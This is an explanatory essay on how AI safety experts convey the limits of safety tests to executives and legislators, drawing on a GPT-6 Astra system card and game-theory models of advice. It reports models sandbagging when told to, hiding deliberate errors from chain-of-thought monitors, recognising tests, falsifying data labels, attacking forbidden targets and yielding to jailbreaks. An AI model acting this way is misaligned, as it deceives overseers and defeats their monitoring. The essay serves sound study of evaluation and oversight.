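# How AI safety experts tell executives and lawmakers what cannot be guaranteed

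## What AI safety measures cannot guarantee, and who has to be told

AI safety experts study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, small testing firms or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most of the systems they study are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text and computer code. When someone connects these models to other software, they can also produce commands that act on a computer. A model that works through a long task this way is called an agent.

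Part of an AI safety expert's work is advising executives, who decide whether to release a model, and legislators, who decide whether the law should regulate that decision. Neither is likely to have run a safety test, so both depend on somebody who has. They would most like to hear that the model is safe, but an honest expert can rarely tell them that. The expert instead explains what the tests found, which failures the safeguards made rarer, and which questions are still open.

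### What counts as a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim that, under stated conditions, a stated harm will not occur or will occur below a stated rate. "The model is safe" is not a guarantee in this sense because it doesn't specify the harm, the rate or the conditions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a full claim, which would be that the probability of an AI system causing a catastrophe, in one setting and over a fixed period, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. A limit is a reason the available evidence does not support such a claim.

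Saying that a safeguard has reduced a risk, or that a model has passed a test, is weaker than a guarantee, but people easily mistake either statement for one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, offers an example of each. It is OpenAI's first model at the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

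An agent that reads web pages and e-mail can run into instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is called prompt injection. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests and safeguards, an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, about two thirds lower than the 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank still has no figure for the chance that its agent will leak customer files next year, because that depends on how many attackers try and whether they know tricks that Gray Swan did not.

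In the test that Astra passed, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI added that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covers two planted services during unusually difficult exercises.

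### A test result is a minimum

Testers know a model can do a dangerous task once it succeeds, but if it fails, they know only that it failed for them, with their tools and in the time they had. OpenAI therefore describes its tests as a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, and lists what might bring out more capability, including further training, longer runs and different supporting software.

The size of the gap can decide how a company classifies a model. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and the company compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real knowledge presumably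 lies somewhere between the two scores, and could be above or below the baseline. OpenAI used the higher score and, based on this and two other tests, treats Astra as a High-capability model in biology as a precaution.

Test results also depend on how long the test runs. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human hints. It took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some of the official release's protections, and 12 more to break into the official release itself, so a team that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure.

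A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted, but the experiment shows that it can do it, so a low score alone no longer establishes low ability.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers run a model through n independent trials and see no failures. If the true chance of failure on one trial is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To see how high p could plausibly be, we can solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

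That figure, 3/n, is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be much lower, or zero, but we can't determine which from the clean record alone.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, testers need about 3 million runs without a failure.

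Two of the counts OpenAI published for Astra show where current practice lies on this scale. Apollo Research, an outside testing firm, ran a simulated research job 20,000 times under one set of instructions and found no case in which Astra falsified the data. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, this time with Astra doing the work. An automated monitor graded the misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and gave no 4s, the grade for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan.

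| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the record leaves open per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 (Apollo's runs) | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 (OpenAI's replayed tasks) | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These bounds are optimistic because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every failure. Thousands of variations on a few situations provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If a monitor catches only a share d of failures, the bound grows to 3/(n × d). OpenAI's first-layer monitor, for example, flagged fewer than half of the runs in which Astra sandbagged on a software benchmark under instruction, even when nobody had told it to conceal the sandbagging. With a monitor like that, the bound after 1,000 clean runs would be more than 0.6%.

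The largest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Apollo's experiment shows how a bound can fail when they don't. In the 20,000 clean runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. In another 10,000 runs of the same job, the instructions omitted that explanation, and Astra falsified labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. That is about eleven times the upper bound from the clean runs. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied to only one way of writing the instructions, so a customer who wrote them differently could not have relied on it.

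UK AISI saw the same sensitivity in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clymer and colleagues use the term distribution shift for a difference between the setting where people test a system and the one where they use it. More trials do not fix this problem, because even 3 million runs in the wrong setting do not show how the system will behave in use.

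Published evaluations often don't even estimate the uncertainty in their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks (standard test sets) in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A decision maker who receives only a score may not know that an error bar is missing.

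### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, as a driver might with an examiner in the car, the test results are a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time.

Apollo looked for signs of this in the reasoning that Astra writes out before it acts. It found them in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure at the second-highest setting was 27.7%. Given this awareness and the fact that it had only three days with the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers and users intend). Advice like this is hard to pass on because it reports a good result without drawing a good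 conclusion from it.

More realistic tests help. In the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, which began from real conversations, Astra expressed suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This sensible check counts in Astra's favour, but it excludes only tasks in which a model stated its suspicion, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

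A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make results look worse than they should. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in them. It may have attacked outside targets only because it knew that none were real. UK AISI was unwilling to assume this, because in earlier real incidents other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before overstepping their limits. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists models' habit of telling tests from real use among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder.

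### Safeguards lower rates and leave a remainder

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, put filters around them, monitor their activity and restrict who may use them. These safety measures are usually only partly effective. One test used a fixed set of hacking prompts that attackers' software had written to get past earlier OpenAI models. With the outer filters switched off, Sol refused 59.0% of the prompts and Astra refused 91.5%, so about one in twelve still got past Astra.

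Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards. If training stops 90% of attacks and a filter independently stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If the same trick defeats both, 10% get through, and adding more layers with the same weakness doesn't help. OpenAI trains its models' biological refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to share a weakness, but outsiders can't easily check how well this works. OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) will exist for any model of this type. Its monitor for misbehaving agents runs while the agents work, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it may miss the misbehaviour altogether.

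An AI model's safety restrictions can fail when a user keeps trying to get around them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, in Tom's Guide, reports that all four held to their restrictions at first but within 12 hours had produced information that could help someone plan an attack. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that it had improved the model considerably since. That is a fair point, but it also shows a continuing difficulty for legislators, who will usually be reading about a model that its maker has already replaced.

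Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model can refuse a request at first and then comply after the user has reframed it enough times, so the refusal rate on an executive's slide covers only the first request.

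### Chain-of-thought monitoring can weaken

Models such as Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model or a person reads this text for signs of misbehaviour. It has been one of the more useful safety measures because a model's intentions often appear there first. It works as long as models need to reason in words and do so openly, and no one can guarantee that either will last. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

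OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. In one of several experiments behind the second finding, testers gave models an ordinary exam question along with an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. A model that cannot control its reasoning to this extent probably can't disguise it either. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, a token being a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

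Following a rule about capital letters is very different from hiding sabotage, so OpenAI tested concealment directly. It told the models to deliberately get the dangerous-knowledge questions wrong and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. UK AISI found a related change in how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. It measured the difficulty of the problems they could solve this way by how long a person would take, and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol.

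This should not be overstated, because OpenAI mostly saw the evasion when it asked for it. Astra also showed no ability to hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so misconduct that takes a lot of thinking should still leave a trace. Monitors with access to the agent's actions as well as its reasoning did far better. In the exercise with the planted target, such a monitor caught every attack that OpenAI had ordered Astra to make. But that result is reassuring only for actions that look bad, such as breaking into a forbidden server. A deliberately wrong answer on a capability test looks like an ordinary mistake, and there the reasoning was the main evidence anyone had.

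In the same exercise, OpenAI found, less expectedly, that Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, even though it wasn't asked to hide anything. A monitor that saw only the reasoning had caught every attack before Astra was told, but caught fewer afterward.

An adviser would need to explain that the two findings interact. Part of the case for better alignment is that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks, against 73 for Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought, which has become less informative. Some of the fall might therefore come from the chain of thought revealing less of the misbehaviour. This probably does not explain all of it, since Astra also did much better in tests that count actions, including the one with the planted target. Still, "half as many flags" is weaker evidence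 of better alignment in September 2026 than it would have been a year earlier.

If later models lose as much again, OpenAI expects "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's new control over its reasoning, and the critics were not necessarily claiming that it did. They were more worried that competitors would take the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide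 standard.

### The chain of decision

Knowing what a safety measure cannot guarantee is useful only to someone who can act on it, and that person is usually several steps away from the tests. Inside a company, a researcher runs the experiments and reads the transcripts. A safety lead combines several teams' results into one assessment. An advisory group reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a small group of leaders decides. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive in most companies, but it seldom rules on a single release. The legislature decides whether to have a regulator, which can ask for documents and impose penalties.

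OpenAI has published the middle steps of its own reporting chain. For Astra, an internal report on safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public received a summary that left out details that might help an attacker. Legislators therefore work from a summary of a report that had already condensed the experiments.

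Summaries of safety results for executives and lawmakers mainly need to keep the conditions attached to those results. For example, it is true and quite informative that an automated monitor gave no grade of 4 in 54,218 simulated replays of coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. If a summary shortens this to "no severe misbehaviour in testing", a director can no longer see that the replays were simulated, that the users were OpenAI employees, or that the count depends on what the monitor could detect.

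Advice can also reach decision makers through channels outside the company, such as public hearings and the press. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, former insiders warned of losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays an Axios story, which cited more than two dozen sources, in which staff at both companies described unreleased models as too dangerous to release safely. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. The staff's warning reached him without going through a safety lead or an advisory group, and it came without the test data.

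### How to tell whether advice changed a decision

When a company delays a model or a senator calls a hearing after experts give advice, the advice may or may not be the reason. Four questions help to judge how strong the connection is. The GAO's chatbot test is a convenient case to try them on, because Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire announced plans for hearings after it.

The GAO's findings came before Hassan's announcement, but the GAO had run the test at her request, so her concern predates the evidence. Advice that a decision maker has requested can still sharpen a view or make it more persuasive to colleagues, though it is very unlikely to have created that view.

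One sign that expert advice influenced a decision is that the decision maker cited it. Tom's Guide attributes the hearing plans to the findings. That is better evidence than no citation, although politicians and executives may cite experts for a choice they had already made. Often they cite no one. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Someone may well have urged the change, but the published change log names no adviser, so an outsider cannot credit one.

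In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and an incident like that might have been enough to produce hearings without the GAO's help. Inside companies, a safety team's memo is likewise only one possible reason for a delayed release. Others include an incident, a lack of computing power or a competitor's timetable.

Comparing similar cases without the advice is the hardest, since no two releases or senators are quite alike. Casar and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii offer a rough comparison for Hassan, because they also pressed for action on AI safety, but in response to the Axios story about staff warnings. If Democrats in Congress were moving toward oversight because of quite different evidence, the GAO's test probably affected the timing and wording of Hassan's plans more than their existence.

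## Why advice gets distorted: theories of advisers and decision makers

Executives and senators get test results through other people, who usually have their own preferences about the decision. A safety researcher may want a slower release than her chief executive does, and a company lobbyist may want a lighter law than the senator does. Economists have studied such advice since the early 1980s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. They had managers, lobbyists and financial advisers in mind, so any conclusion about AI safety advice is an inference from their models.

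*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of these models into two families. In cheap-talk models, the adviser can say anything and the listener can't check it. In models of verifiable disclosure, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each introduced in 1981, the adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. AI safety advice mixes the two, since someone with access to the logs can check a count of failures, but nobody can check whether an expert who says "I don't trust this result" means it.

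### An expert who wants more caution

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the basic cheap-talk model. An expert learns something that a decision maker doesn't know and sends a message. The decision maker then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the expert reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, corrected mistakes in one of its proofs without changing the theorem.

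Suppose the true risk of a release is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the expert knows it. The executive chooses a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to equal the risk. The expert wants it to be 0.1 higher than the risk, and the executive knows this. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one they wanted.

Reporting the exact number doesn't work. If the executive believed whatever number he heard, an expert who saw a risk of 0.3 would say 0.4 to get the caution she wants. He would learn to subtract 0.1, she would add another 0.1, and so on.

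A coarser message can work, because exaggerating then means a large jump. Let the expert say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at t. After "low", the executive knows that the risk lies between 0 and t, and his best choice is the midpoint, t/2. After "high", it is (1 + t)/2. An expert who sees a risk of exactly t must be indifferent between the two responses, or she would do better with a different cut-off. The level she wants there, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

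t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 0.25

The cutoff t is 0.3, and the executive responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. An expert who sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two people want. With a gap of 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8. These add up to more than 1 even if x is zero, so a third message is impossible. A third message would need a gap below 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages, the lower range has length 0.5 minus twice the gap, so it disappears when the gap reaches 0.25. At that gap or above, the expert can't say anything credible,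 because she would say "high" whatever she had seen.

Economists call the result babbling, meaning that the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of how honestly language models give advice, points out that babbling can happen even when the gap is small. If an executive never listens, the expert has no reason to choose her words carefully, which in turn gives him no reason to listen.

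Without advice, the executive would choose 0.5 and have an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. Hearing only "low" or "high" cuts his average loss by 63%, to 0.031. The vagueness hurts the expert too. Her average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to reporting the exact number. Her wish for extra caution makes her less believable, and she ends up worse off than if she had been unable to exaggerate.

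AI safety advice can draw too weak a response when the risk is highest. A researcher who sees a risk of 0.35 and one who sees 0.95 both say "high", and both get a response of 0.65, which is far too little for the second. "Low" covers a much narrower range, so an expert known to be cautious is most informative when she says that a release is fine. The pattern reverses for a company that advises a senator and wants 0.1 less caution than he does. The cut-off moves to 0.7, the responses become 0.35 and 0.85, and the warning becomes the more precise message. The senator should therefore take more notice when the company says that its own product is dangerous than when it says the product is safe.

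Safety frameworks also use a few broad levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, but this is weak evidence for the model. A company may use broad levels because each one triggers a set of safeguards, and it would want such levels even if everybody told the exact truth.

The limit of two messages also depends on how people communicate. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that both sides can be better off when the channel sometimes garbles the message. They describe an earlier example by Roger Myerson, in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and uses it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this ambiguity makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have failed. Blume and colleagues also discuss others' work on mediators and on several rounds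 of conversation, both of which can improve on a single message.

The most practical of these results is that a decision maker can do better by committing in advance to let an arbitrator decide, based on the expert's messages, than by staying free to choose a response. A safety framework is a loose version of this commitment. If a company has promised to add certain safeguards once its experts report a certain capability, the experts know what their report will lead to, though the promise helps only to the extent that they expect the company to keep it.

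The direction of the distortion is a safer prediction than its size, so the 0.3 should not be taken too literally. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017), a lecture, argued that people reach equilibrium mainly by learning from clear precedents, and that experiments show they rarely do the circular reasoning it requires in new situations. They tend to start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust for the speaker's motives by only a step or two. In a model of this behavior, even a message from someone with opposite interests can influence the listener. AI companies make few major release decisions, and each involves a new AI model, so executives have few precedents to learn from. Some will believe too much of what they are told, and others will discount it too much.

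### Test results that a company can hold back

Listeners are better protected from distorted advice when the evidence can be checked. Suppose a test gives every model a grade from A to E, all equally likely, and a company may publish its grade or say nothing but cannot fake it. If nobody published, outsiders would assume an average grade of C, so companies with an A or a B would publish. The silent companies would then have grades of C, D or E, with an average of D, so those with a C would publish too. Only companies with a D or an E would still be silent, so those with a D would publish to avoid being mistaken for an E. Outsiders could then infer that any company still silent had an E.

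This process is known as unravelling, and it leads outsiders to treat silence as the worst possible news. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, observed that in most theories of the time, full disclosure was optimal when people could make credible announcements. In practice, companies withhold plenty of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, had asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their share price without changing what the firm will earn. One of his answers was that outsiders don't know whether the manager has anything to disclose, so they can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or none.

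Suppose 100 companies each have an AI model, and 20 of the models have a serious problem. Each company has a 60% chance of having run the tests that would reveal it, and companies publish only good results. On average, companies with sound models test 48 and publish the results, and leave the other 32 untested. Companies whose models have a problem test 12 and hide what they found, and leave 8 untested. In total, 52 companies publish nothing, and 20 of them have a model with a problem. So when a company publishes nothing, the chance that its model has a problem is 20/52, or about 38%, up from 20% before its silence was known.

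The chance that a silent company is hiding something is lower still, 12/52 or 23%. That is what makes silence attractive. A company with a bad result looks like a 38% risk when its model is certain to have the problem, because 40 companies that never ran the tests are silent along with it. The better outsiders know that the tests took place, the less cover there is:

| Chance that the company ran the tests | Chance of a problem, given silence |
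|---|---|
| 30% | 26% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

The example assumes perfect tests. If tests catch only half of the problems, companies will publish 54 good results, 6 of them for models that have the problem. A good result then leaves a risk of 11%, and silence implies a risk of only 30%. The weaknesses of AI tests therefore make good news less reassuring and make it easier for a company to stay silent.

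A legislature could require companies to list every safety test they have run, even without the scores. Outsiders could then ask about each missing result, and the reasoning that leads to full disclosure would begin to apply again. However, a company might respond by running fewer tests to avoid bad results, unless the rule also specified which tests to run.

Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it would damage the business itself. AI companies also have a public-safety reason, because publishing a working attack on a model is dangerous. OpenAI left such details out of its public summary on Astra. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company omitted something for a legitimate reason or to avoid embarrassment, though a reviewer with confidential access could.

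Asking a second expert doesn't reliably correct distorted advice. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that having more advisers, or better outside information, leads each adviser to reveal more in some settings and less in others, and the decision maker can end up worse off. Embedded evaluators might therefore lead a company's own staff to reveal more, or they might give the staff a reason to leave the bad news to somebody else.

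### Bosses who grade advice by their own opinion

An adviser may also distort her advice because she wants to do well at work, even if she doesn't care about the decision. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that judge their employees' work subjectively. A manager who can't see how hard an employee investigated a question can still compare her answer with his own impression. This is reasonable, since both are trying to find the same truth and careful work should bring her closer to it, but it also rewards her for guessing what he thinks.

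Suppose a researcher thinks a safeguard has a 60% chance of failing, and she has heard her manager put it at 10%. If he grades her on how closely they agree, she does best by reporting a number somewhere in between. He may then take her number as independent support for his opinion, although it partly reflects that opinion. This can happen even if nobody has threatened her and the manager sincerely wants the truth.

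Safety teams seem especially exposed to this pressure to conform. Sales figures show how well a sales team is doing, but nothing may go wrong even when a safety team does its job badly. With few objective results to go by, a manager relies more on impressions. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to push decisions toward the top of the firm.

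In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed that firms must choose between effort and honesty, and showed that a well-designed contract can secure both. If they are right, yes-men are a sign of badly designed pay, and a company could discourage them by changing its contracts.

Block (2001), in a *Comment* on Prendergast's paper, objected that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the problem lies in government. His piece appeared in a journal of the free-market Austrian school and offers more assertion than evidence. His mechanism looks weak for AI safety because the market has very little to react to before a rare disaster. A company could make a lot of money for years while following flattering safety advice.

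A related distortion affects which remedy the adviser proposes. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who can also reject them all. The agent leans toward projects that look good to the principal, even when both would be better off with another. A safety lead who thinks a model needs two more months of work, but expects her chief executive to refuse, may recommend an extra filter instead. She would be giving him the best advice she thinks he will take, and he may never learn that she preferred the delay.

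### Warnings that make the adviser look biased

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that advice can be distorted even when the adviser and the executive want exactly the same thing, provided the executive isn't sure that they do and will need the adviser's help again.

In his model, the truth is one of two equally likely states, which here can be "dangerous" and "safe". The adviser sees evidence that is usually but not always right. Most likely she shares the decision maker's aims, but there is some chance that she is biased and always wants the same action. At an AI company, this could be an alarmist who always wants more delay. The decision maker hears her advice, acts, finds out the truth, and updates his opinion of her. They then repeat the process with a new question.

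Suppose an executive is 80% confident that his adviser is unbiased, and her evidence is right three times in four. An unbiased adviser reports what she sees, while an alarmist always warns. If she says "safe", his confidence rises to 100%, because an alarmist would never say it. If she warns and is wrong, it falls to 50%. If she warns and is right, it still falls, to 75%, because an alarmist would have been right as well. If she warns and he delays the release, so that nobody ever learns whether the model was dangerous, it falls to 67%. This last case may be the most common in AI safety, because if a delay prevents harm, nobody sees the evidence that would have justified it.

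Every warning therefore reduces the adviser's credibility somewhat, even when it is correct. If she expects more important questions later, she has a reason to say "safe" when she doesn't believe it. Even an adviser who isn't vain or worried about her job may do this so that the executive will listen next time. But the executive can work this out, and he will take her reassurance less seriously. Morris found that if the later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, her advice now conveys no information.

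Morris notes that the damage is worst when the present decision matters least. This is little comfort to AI companies, because nobody can be sure in advance which decisions are minor. A small exception to a monitoring rule doesn't seem worth risking credibility over, so a team could let through a long series of them.

The direction of the distortion depends on what the listener suspects. If a legislator suspects that an expert is secretly on the industry's side, he will think less of her when she says a law is unnecessary, so she has a reason to sound more worried than she is. If he suspects some experts of alarmism and others of complacency, honest experts can still convey what they believe when there are only two messages to choose from. When experts can choose from a full scale, Morris expects them to cluster in the middle. The experts on a panel might all call a risk "moderate" because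 they agree that it is, or because each is avoiding the two ends of the scale.

All this applies to soft information, meaning judgement that the adviser can't prove. If she can later show what evidence she had, concern for her reputation keeps her honest. A dated record of the evidence behind each recommendation should therefore protect a frank adviser, though it can't capture a hunch. It also helps if she dislikes lying, as many scientists surely do.

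### Organisational silence

These models have one adviser and one listener. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why whole organisations fail to raise problems that many of their members know about. Their theory has no equations.

In Morrison and Milliken's theory, silence in an organization begins with senior managers who dislike negative feedback, as most people do, and who believe, without saying so, that employees are mainly out for themselves, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions at the top, set up few ways for bad news to travel upward, and tend to dismiss it when it reaches them. Employees see this, talk to one another, and come to share the view that speaking up is useless, dangerous, or both. Morrison and Milliken call this shared view a climate of silence.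 New staff can pick it up from colleagues without ever trying to raise a problem themselves.

The managers then hear few complaints and conclude that things are going well. This mistake is the theory's main addition to the economic models. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the executive knows how far the expert's wishes differ from his own and adjusts for it, whereas these managers don't know that there is anything to adjust for. Executives at an AI company could have an advisory group and a reporting line and still hear little from either if staff have concluded that the release date is already fixed.

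### When alarm pays

The pressures described so far mostly lead experts to say too little. Critics of AI safety experts often suspect them of overstating the risk, and the theories partly support that suspicion. A safety team gets a larger budget if the company believes the risk is large. Outside researchers can gain grants, invitations and influence. Companies can also gain, since calling a model "too dangerous to release widely" suggests to customers and investors that it is powerful. New rules may be harder on smaller rivals that can't afford a compliance department.

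The senator can treat a company's warnings as precise only if he can assume that the company wants less caution than he does. If he thinks it may benefit from alarm and so want strict rules, he learns less from its warnings. He may not know which way the company leans, and most legislators are probably in this position.

Morris identifies two benefits of suspicion. A biased adviser restrains herself when people are watching for bias, and the listener gradually learns whom to trust. But suspicion also suppresses honest warnings, and whether this harm outweighs the benefits depends on the case.

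One way to weigh a warning is to ask what the person who gave it stood to lose by giving it. With cheap talk, the speaker loses nothing. A company that delays a product loses sales, which would be expensive for a company that only wanted attention, and an employee who holds shares usually loses money if her warning stops a release. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for Astra in biology falls between cheap talk and these cases, since it made the model look more capable but also called for stronger safeguards. A self-interested warning can still be true, so suspicion about the motive is a reason to ask for more evidence and not a substitute for examining it.

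### Predictions that data could test

Several of these theories predict that staff will understate risks to their bosses, so finding that they do would not show which theory is right. Better tests use cases where the theories make different predictions.

Prendergast's and Morris's theories make different predictions about a company whose chief executive is privately very worried about AI. If Prendergast is right, the staff should exaggerate risks to match the executive's view. In Morris's model, the executive's own view matters less than what he suspects about the staff, so they should still hold back if he thinks safety people are alarmists. A company could check for yes-men by randomly choosing some reviewers to write their assessments before they hear management's view and others to write theirs afterwards. If the second group's estimates are closer to management's, the difference is the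 effect Prendergast describes.

Anonymous forecasts would help show whether experts change how alarmed they sound to suit their audience. An expert who sounds less alarmed with her boss than in an anonymous survey is probably under pressure to conform. If she sounds more alarmed in public than in the survey, she may benefit in some way from sounding alarmed. Both could be true of the same person, and a study of only one audience would miss that.

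In the last round of Morris's game, advisers have no reputation left to protect, so the unbiased adviser tells the truth and the biased one pushes as hard as she can for the decision she prefers. Employees who are leaving a company should therefore be franker on average, but their warnings should also include more exaggeration, so a resignation does not prove that a warning is sincere. This prediction applies less to someone who leaves for another job in AI safety, because her reputation goes with her.

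To test the theory of cheap talk, researchers can measure whether decision makers respond differently to a serious warning and an extremely serious one. The difference should be larger when the adviser's aims are close to their own, and almost zero when they think she would object to any release. Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest test a related question, whether listeners discount a biased adviser's advice enough.

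The disclosure models predict that companies will publish more bad results once a rule makes them list the tests they have run, even if the rule doesn't require scores. If a comparison of companies before and after such a rule shows no increase, the most likely explanation is that the public isn't taking silence as a sign of bad results, though Grossman and Milgrom expected it to.

If Morrison and Milliken are right, organisational silence should vary more between companies than between individuals within them. People in the same company should give similar answers about whether speaking up is worthwhile, even if they have never tried it, and a new hotline should change little while managers keep dismissing the concerns people report. Fear of legal liability would also keep people quiet, so the fairest comparison is between companies that face the same laws and use similar contracts.

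## What official documents say about limits

AI companies publish long documents about the risks of their models. Anyone can compare the opening summary with the rest of the document, so these documents are good evidence of how companies describe limits to the people who have to act on them. They are weaker evidence of private advice, because an executive may have heard a blunter version in a meeting.

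### What each document commits a company to

A system card reports on work already done, so it commits the developer to little more than describing that work accurately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as High in biology and hacking but below High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

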